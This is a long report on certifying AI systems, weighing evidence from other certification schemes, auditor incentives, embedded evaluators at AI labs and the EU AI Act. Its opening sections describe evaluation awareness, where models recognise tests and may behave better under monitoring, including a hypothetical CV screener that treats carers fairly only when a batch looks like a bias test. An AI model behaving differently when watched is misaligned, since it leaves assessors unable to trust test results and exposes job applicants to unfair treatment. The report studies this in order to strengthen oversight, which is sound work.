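Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. It adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

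Such remarks are an imperfect measure of a model's awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Clear cases occurred mostly in scenarios that signalled a test or were extreme, such as one in which the model was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. The number of remarks can therefore rise without a matching rise in awareness, and counting them misses awareness that the model never expresses.

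A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a certificate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and counts of remarks about being tested do not show how often that happens. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that because of this possibility, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, no longer considers capability tests before release sufficient on their own. Rao and colleagues also list deceptive behaviour under monitoring as an obstacle to checking systems after release.

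Unlike simple scoring software, a language model that ranks CVs might detect a test if it receives a batch of almost identical CVs that differ only in a two-year career break. If it then treats carers fairly only because the batch looks like a bias test, the assessor learns nothing about how it treats real carers. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the 3/n limit on the failure rate assumes that tests resemble actual use. An assessor could instead place a few test CVs among real applications, with the employer's consent, or examine the software's logs of past decisions.

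Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for criteria about behaviour than for criteria that assessors check in documents and settings. A record of where the training data came from is the same whether or not the model suspects a test, and so is a setting that prevents an agent from making payments above $100. But if the criterion is that the agent should *choose* not to make such payments, the agent may behave differently in the test than in use. People can falsify documents, and a report of test results is only as good as the tests. Still, for agents with access to money or sensitive data, evaluation awareness is a reason to certify what the agent is able to do as well as how it behaves.

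AIUC warns that a model's account of its own reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, which is a reason not to rely on that account. AIUC recommends that financial firms keep records of what an agent received, which tools it used, who approved its actions and what happened as a result. These records come from actual use, so an assessor can compare them with the agent's behaviour in the test.

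### Which gaps can a scheme close?

A certificate can specify the version, settings and use that the assessor tested. An employer can then compare its own installation with the one tested, which largely closes the gap between model and system. It is also clear that the certificate doesn't cover a new version. If the certificate states how many repeats and variations the software had to pass, buyers can judge the software's consistency too. But a narrow certificate covers fewer customers, and a vendor whose clients all use different settings may need many certificates. A narrow certificate also doesn't address the problem of a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

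Incident reports come from real use, so they can reveal failures that the tests missed, including failures by a model that recognised it was being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to aviation, where reporting is mandatory, and to medicines, whose side effects authorities track after approval. AI has several incident databases, but Rao and colleagues found that they use different criteria, depend heavily on news coverage and receive few reports from companies, which have little incentive to report. AIUC proposes a common classification that would include near misses, in which someone or something prevented the harm in time.

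Incident reports work best for failures that people notice, such as an unauthorised refund. A rejected carer sees only a rejection letter and has nothing to report. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that harms spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any single case. To find unfair treatment of carers, someone has to compare the results of many applicants, so a scheme needs regular checks of the software's decisions as well as a channel for complaints.

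A certifier can act on these findings by withdrawing the certificate. According to AI CERTs, a certificate under the UL scheme can be suspended without notice if the product changes or fails to meet the requirements, and manufacturers that lose the certificate must remove the mark. Withdrawal protects later buyers if they check whether the certificate is still valid. It does not reopen applications the software has already rejected, and existing customers may keep using the software. If the product is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, withdrawal cannot retrieve the copies already downloaded.

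A vendor with only an ethics code faces all of these problems too. Its supplier may replace the model, its software may give different answers to the same CV, and the recruiters using it may stop checking rejections. If an update makes certified software give carers lower scores, an assessor can compare the new results with those of the certified version, and the certifier can suspend the certificate. With only an ethics code, there may be no earlier test to compare with, and there is no certificate to suspend.

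## Has certification changed behaviour where it has been tried?

There is hardly any evidence on whether AI certificates make vendors behave better. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and AIUC-1 from 2025, and there are no public figures for comparing how certified and uncertified systems treat people. Other industries have had certificates for decades, and researchers have studied what happened to factory emissions, company survival and website safety.

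### Do certified factories pollute less?

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. It requires a factory to have policies, targets and procedures for managing its effect on the environment, but it sets no limit on emissions, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how unfairly software may treat carers. The United States is a good place to test whether certification affects emissions anyway, because many plants there must report their toxic releases to the EPA whether or not they are certified.

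*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 facilities that count as major sources of air pollution under American law. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than the others did, even though the standard has what Potoski and Prakash call a "weak sword", meaning weak monitoring and sanctions. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they also found, in a sample of about 3,700 facilities, that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. They describe the standard as a club whose good name benefits its members, who would get little credit for cleaning up on their own.

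Comparisons of certified and uncertified firms can mislead because better firms may be more likely to certify. Suppose that well-run factories cut their emissions by 10% a year and badly run ones by 2%, and that a certificate makes no difference to either. If 80% of certified factories are well run, compared with 20% of uncertified ones, certified factories will cut emissions by 8.4% on average and uncertified ones by 3.6%. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly attribute the difference of 4.8 percentage points to the certificate.

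Potoski and Prakash partly dealt with this by adjusting for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, so that they compared facilities with similar histories. This removes differences that already showed in the records, but it doesn't help when a new manager decides in the same year to clean up the plant and to apply for a certificate.

An instrumental variable, which makes certification more likely but has no other connection with pollution, can help with hidden differences of this kind. If a foreign customer began to demand certificates from all its suppliers for reasons unrelated to pollution, both well-run and badly run factories would get certified, and a later fall in their emissions would more plausibly be due to the certificate. The method depends on the instrument having no other connection with pollution, which nobody can prove.

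Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, applied a version of the method to American makers of transport equipment, estimating the effect at different levels of pollution instead of a single average. They concluded that encouraging certification might reduce on-site pollution from large firms, but that other economic incentives or regulation might be necessary for small firms and for off-site pollution.

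Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, an earlier version of the paper, list four other studies, from 2005 to 2015, that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. One reason they suggest for the differing results is that a heavily polluting plant may seek a certificate to relieve public pressure and attract fewer inspections, in which case its pollution may hardly fall, or may even rise. When Potoski and Prakash (2013) returned to the subject with data from several countries, in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution*, they still described the effect of voluntary programmes as debated.

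The favourable studies of ISO 14001 are large and try to correct for self-selection, so there is reason to think certification has some effect. But the effect seems to depend on the kind of plant, and a buyer can't assume that a particular certified factory pollutes less than an uncertified one.

### Do certified companies do better work?

ISO 9001 is the equivalent standard for quality management. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. To account for self-selection, they estimated each company's chance of adopting the standard from its characteristics, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had a similar chance. This matching was important because only about 0.6% of companies adopted the standard in any one year, according to the study's online appendix, so the typical non-adopter may have been a very different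 kind of business.

Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards than those that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at adopters. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

Researchers can match companies only on recorded characteristics, and the data do not record an owner's ambition. If customers prefer certified suppliers, a certificate will bring in orders and help a company survive even when its products have not improved. The injury figures are more informative about conduct because customers' preferences do not directly affect them, and those figures improved only a little. The parallel finding for a CV-screening vendor would be that certification wins it customers, which does nothing for the carers its software rejects.

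### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and payment pages. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. According to the conference version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), he looked up about half a million of the most popular websites in ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its systems entered a new email address in every form they found and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

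| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The TRUSTe result held when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways than a simple page of text.

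A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman's counts imply the opposite for TRUSTe, whose seal was on about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. This is worse than the lemons model predicts for a certificate that everyone can get, which would be uninformative but not misleading.

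Bad sites could gain much from TRUSTe's seal at little risk. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and some of its rules repeated what the law or credit card companies already required. It received 3,416 complaints from users between January 2003 and the time of the study, and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

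TRUSTe's rules also did not cover everything that SiteAdvisor tested. A site could send hundreds of emails a week or bundle spyware with its downloads without breaking those rules. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have met TRUSTe's criteria, which would make them cases of means-ends decoupling, not of wrongly granted certificates. Edelman defends his measure by arguing that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

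TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change its policies, its practices or the site itself before it received the seal. Both sides could be right. TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified, but if the worst sites were keenest to apply, certified sites could still have been worse than average. Edelman's result is bad news for visitors who relied on the seal, but it does not show that certification made any site worse, because he compared sites with and without the seal and had no measurements from before sites applied.

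TRUSTe described its processes as rigorous, but the US Federal Trade Commission (2015) later alleged in a complaint that the company had failed to carry out promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The settlement prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies.

BBBOnLine was stricter. An applicant had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles consumers' complaints, and have a satisfactory record there. Three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites were bad, which Edelman sees as a sign that careful assessment works, but these numbers are too small to show that its members were better than average. When he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was unfavourable, though that too could be chance. At the time of the study, its website reported only 631 certificates issued, and the privacy programme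 later closed to new applicants. The low number suggests that strict checks are difficult to provide at scale for the fees that websites will pay.

The quality of TRUSTe's members declined over time. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of 319 a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct, so the figures are approximate. He suggests that because visitors learn slowly, less reputable companies could profit for a time from the good name that reputable ones had given the seal.

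### A valid certificate for dangerous implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed its quality-management system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them throughout Europe. For years the company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff removed the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

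TÜV Rheinland had examined the company's documents and procedures, but not implants from hospital stock. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's medical device regulation, adopted the same year, requires unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

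The PIP case shows that a certifier can follow the usual procedure for years without noticing that the product on sale differs from the one in the files. As a single case of deliberate fraud, it doesn't show how often certified manufacturers cheat. An AI vendor could commit the same kind of fraud with less effort, by giving the assessor one version of its software and customers another. A certifier would have a good chance of detecting this if it opened an account as an ordinary customer and ran its tests there.

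### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on certifiers' incentives comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there requires plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Plants normally choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose about half at random for a reform with four parts:

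1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received more money.

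Under the usual system, auditors already had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Despite these safeguards, they reported false readings. For particulates, a common air pollutant, only 7% of the readings reported by auditors in the control group were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers' readings. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, low enough for the plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. A complete audit cost more than most plants paid, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

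Over all pollutants, the estimates by Duflo and colleagues imply roughly these shares of readings within the limit:

| | According to auditors | According to the engineers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest people.

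Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Duflo and colleagues measured the plants' air and water pollution, whereas the experiment on the ACM's ethics code recorded only what developers said they would do.

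The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because plants got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fees without reporting more accurately, and rechecks would be a weak incentive if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired again. Some false reporting continued, with auditors in the reformed system putting 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in the first year. Two years is also a short time for plants and auditors to find ways around new rules.

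Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries, but they cite some supporting evidence from finance. A study compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Gujarat's regulator adopted the main ideas. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved changes in 2012, and its revised scheme of January 2015 provides for random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks. 3ie supported the experiment and so has an interest in its success. Its summary has no figures on whether auditors stayed honest after the researchers left.

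### What does a label do to people's trust in AI?

The available research on certifying AI itself concerns attitudes rather than behaviour. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and then surveyed 302, a sample that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. None of the participants worked with AI. The study used the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss mark for digital services.

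Each participant in the survey chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it, from 0 to 100. The researchers then described the label and asked participants to rate the same AI again, now with the label.

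| Average rating | Without label | With label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four increases are too large to be chance. Scharowski and colleagues report an especially large increase for hiring, where willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64, although only 66 people had chosen that case. On average, people trusted high-stakes AI with the label less than they trusted low-stakes AI without it.

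The design probably exaggerates the effect. Participants who rated the same AI before and after reading about a label could guess what the researchers were interested in. No control group rated the AI twice without seeing a label, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have risen anyway. The situations were imaginary, and people may pay less attention to a small logo on a real website. The label's owner contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample but, according to the paper, had no part in the research.

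People in the interviews interpreted the label loosely. Eleven of the 12 said the security criteria matched their expectations, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some wanted information on how often the AI was right and worried that a label without it could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. When participants were free to name who should award such a label, 49% named the government and 37% a non-governmental organisation, but only 5% named a company.

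Participants' trust rose even though they learned nothing about how well the AI worked. A label that raises trust in this way does good only if it is accurate. If it persuades ten more employers to buy labelled CV-screening software, and nine in ten labelled products are fair, nine of those employers will probably get a fair one. If the certifier hands out labels the way TRUSTe did, employers who follow the label will show what Duenser and Douglas would call overtrust. They will end up with worse software than if they had chosen at random, and candidates will suffer most of the harm.

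Scharowski and colleagues add that buyers cannot treat the absence of a voluntary label as a warning, because the product may have failed the audit or its maker may never have applied. They recommend that labels come with performance figures such as accuracy, which would help buyers tell a good certified product from a barely adequate one.

### Will buyers and investors ask for certificates?

A certificate changes behaviour only if someone with money or power cares about it. CDEI found that some sustainability schemes had failed because users did not recognise them. It also distinguished between companies that seek certification because of their values or brand, moderately interested ones that need a market incentive, and the least interested, which may need rules imposed on them. This fits the self-selection problem in the ISO studies, since the companies most likely to volunteer are often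 those that need to change least.

SOC 2, the American data-security standard, is the usual example of a market incentive that worked. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, large customers' demand for SOC 2 reports spread along supply chains without any law requiring them. A small software firm that wanted a bank as a customer had to get the report, whether or not it thought the report was useful. The paper gives no adoption figures, though, and wide adoption is not evidence that suppliers lose less data.

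Corporate customers had a strong reason to ask suppliers for SOC 2 reports, because a supplier that leaks their data exposes them to lawsuits and angry customers of their own. An employer has less reason to demand proof that CV-screening software is fair to carers. The employer may miss some good applicants, but it will rarely know which, and few rejected candidates will find out enough to sue. SOC 2 therefore supports the case for certifying the security of AI systems more than the case for certifying their fairness.

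Investors could also apply pressure. Most respondents to the survey of venture capitalists mentioned earlier thought responsible AI was good for business, but few rated their own risk assessment as good (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Reframe Venture and two partner organisations surveyed the 56 investors between September 2025 and February 2026. According to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, written by the survey's research lead, only 27% thought they had enough expertise in responsible AI, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance matters in general. About half expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money from their own backers.

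The 14% who rated their risk assessment as good were about eight people. The organisers promote responsible investment in AI, and investors who answer such a survey are probably more interested in the topic than most. They also reported what they believed, not which companies they funded. The survey does suggest a use for certificates, since investors who can't assess AI risks themselves might listen to someone who can. But these investors will also find it hard to tell a demanding certificate from an easy one.

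### Which findings carry over to AI?

The results from Gujarat apply best to AI certification, because most AI certifiers also depend on fees from the companies they assess, and a reputation for leniency would bring them clients in the same way. A scheme could assign assessors at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a laboratory can store the exact version of the software and run the same CVs through it again, so rechecking should be easier in that respect.

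Rechecks worked in Gujarat because auditors and engineers used the same procedure to measure the same pollutants. AI assessors could do the same for a criterion such as the gap in rejection rates between carers and other suitable applicants. It is much harder for one such as "adequate human oversight", on which two honest assessors may disagree. Rechecks also can't reveal a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. Gujarat's plants cleaned up under threat of losing their electricity, whereas the vendor of an AI system with a voluntary certificate risks losing only the customers who care about the certificate.

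The favourable findings on ISO 14001 are a weaker guide to ISO/IEC 42001. Plant managers can measure emissions, and their equipment changes slowly, so the effects of good management have time to appear in the measurements. An AI vendor may manage its work well, yet its software can become unfair as soon as its supplier replaces the underlying model. Researchers could study ISO 14001 because plants had to report their pollutant releases. AI vendors have no general duty to report how their systems treat different groups, so researchers could not repeat those studies for AI today.

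TRUSTe's history is a reason not to judge an AI certification scheme by its first customers. Well-known companies often join early, and their reputation may attract applicants that want to benefit from it. This risk is greatest where applicants largely assess themselves and certifiers rarely withdraw certificates. AIUC-1's quarterly tests differ meaningfully from TRUSTe's procedures if vendors sometimes fail them.

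An experiment could provide stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. A public body could offer free certification to a random half of the vendors that want it, then test every vendor's software a year later through ordinary customer accounts. Because the offers would be random, the two groups would start with similar shares of careful and careless vendors, and any later difference in how their software treated carers would be due to the offer of certification.

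## Who should certify, and should the law require it?

A vendor that wants a certificate for its CV-screening software normally chooses the certifier and pays the fee. Factories in Gujarat hired their pollution auditors the same way, and false reports became much rarer when auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a common fund.

Other payers would bring other problems. If employers paid for assessments, each would prefer to let another employer pay and then read the result. Insurers would care most about the losses their policies cover, which rarely include a rejected candidate's losses. A public fund could pay for assessments that protect candidates, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want many systems refused certification.

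Vendors can influence certification through more than payment. If a vendor can choose among ten certifiers, it can go to the most lenient one even when a common fund pays them all. An assessor who takes no money still needs access to the system, and the vendor can decline to renew that access. If the vendor controls publication, buyers may never hear about a serious fault that an honest assessor finds.

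### Rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, deals with some of these pressures. A certifier may not design or sell the product it certifies, or advise the client on how to pass. Whoever decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. The certifier must also keep checking for threats to its impartiality and offer a procedure for complaints and appeals. But the standard lets applicants choose and pay their certifier.

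Certifiers of management systems follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI for certifiers that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS, the British accreditation body, based its programme for accrediting these certifiers on ISO/IEC 17021-1.

An employer therefore has to check what a certifier's accreditation covers. A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to judge how a vendor manages its AI work, but may have no experience measuring whether software rejects too many carers. To certify the software itself, the certifier would need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 for a scheme with suitable criteria, and a competent laboratory to run the tests.

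Accreditation bodies need supervision too. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which may not compete for business with those of other countries. These bodies review one another's work. The United States has several competing accreditation bodies, so a certifier can look for a lenient one, just as a vendor can look for a lenient certifier. Competition may also make accreditation cheaper and faster, which matters in a field with few accredited certifiers.

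### The accord's missing definition

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article in Fortune, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without these definitions, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

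Desai runs Schellman, an assurance firm that would gain business if the accord required accredited assessors. She also praises the joint offer of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and Schellman is an AIUC-1 auditor. Her commercial interest is a reason to scrutinize her remedies, but the gap in the accord is real.

She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. ISO/IEC 17065 would prohibit a certifier from doing this, but the accord does not. The developer could also restrict the assessment to two controls it knows are sound. Customers who hear only that an independent firm gave a favourable report might think it had approved the whole system.

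Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work. Disclosure would take little effort and be hard to object to. Qualifications are harder to set because an assessment needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while auditors know how to examine controls and records. Desai acknowledges that neither background alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A rule modelled on accountancy could exclude small research groups that understand advanced models better than any accounting firm.

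### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the accord's signatories let outside evaluators into their offices in late 2026. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit evaluator METR. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

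The first results came out on 5 November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competing developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

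Readers can therefore see how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

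The number of redactions is a poor measure of an assessor's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they knew fewer secrets than the team that later worked inside the company.

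In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

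| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact material in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |
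| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, faces a further restriction. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

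Outsiders often learn what to look for through informal conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

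Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce will give its complete findings, including results it may not publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on the findings, but outsiders will learn nothing from this pilot about models that OpenAI uses only internally, however capable they are.

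METR likewise relies on donations, but it says AI companies have given it free access to their models. Such groups depend less on individual companies than a certifier funded by fees does, but they still need each company's permission to evaluate its models again.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI is harder to call independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the work resembles a contractor's. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

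None of these assessments leads to a certificate. The assessors publish findings and reasoned judgements, but they do not test a product against criteria that would let buyers compare it with competing products. An undated post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Embedded assessment suits new risks for which nobody can yet write good criteria. Certifiers of CV-screening software could borrow its practice of publishing a list of the evidence they asked for and did not get.

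Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would matter more than funding to an organisation like METR, because it would prevent a company from ending an inconvenient assessment by withdrawing permission.

### A profession that begins with an ethics code

Britain has tried to build the supply of competent assessors before requiring anyone to use them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. "Assurance" includes testing, auditing and advice as well as certification. Independent firms make up a small part of the market, so the total is a poor guide to how many certifiers an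 employer could hire.

The roadmap describes three ways to improve the quality of assessors' work, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The government could support certificates for individual professionals, certificates for particular assessment methods, or accreditation of whole firms. It decided to start with certifying professionals.

Certifying a firm's method, such as the way it audits software for bias, would tell buyers more about the work they are paying for. But according to Tech Monitor, the government judged this too complex, slow and expensive for now, and did not consider accrediting firms viable in the near future. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that even a regulated professional body might be premature because AI is changing so fast.

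The UK government's first steps were therefore a consortium, a list of the skills an assessor needs and a voluntary code of ethics for the profession. Such a code has the same weakness as AI companies' ethics codes. The government also promised a fund for new assessment methods. Work continued in 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the chartered institute for IT (BCS) leads the work on professional standards, and the trade association techUK leads the industry advisory group.

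Certifying individual assessors cannot protect them from pressure from their employers. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and many still reported readings that suited their clients. A qualified assessor of CV-screening software would face the same pressure if the firm's largest client threatened to leave.

### Who assesses high-risk systems in Europe?

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but in most cases the provider can do it itself. An outside assessor under the Act is called a "notified body", because a member state designates it and notifies the European Commission.

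| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The body that assesses the product |

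The CV-screening vendor belongs in the first row. It must manage risks, document and test the software, and arrange for human oversight. It then checks its own work, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This self-certification is stricter than an ethics code because the requirements are law, an authority can demand the documents, and the vendor can be fined. But no independent assessor has to examine the software before an employer buys it.

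This choice had practical reasons. Europe had few bodies able to assess AI, and requiring their use for every hiring tool or exam-grading system could have caused long delays. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to more systems later.

Legal requirements such as "appropriate accuracy" are too general to test directly, so European standards bodies are turning them into detailed technical standards. When the Commission cites one of these "harmonised standards" in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Anyone who disputes this "presumption of conformity" has to show why the system does not meet them. Providers may use another method, but then they have to show that it satisfies the law.

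In 2023 the Commission asked two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to try to finish key standards by the end of 2026.

This delay led to a dispute over dates. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties for hiring software and other listed uses would start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the duties to the availability of standards, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Many guides still give the 2024 dates, so a vendor should rely only on the latest consolidated text of the Act.

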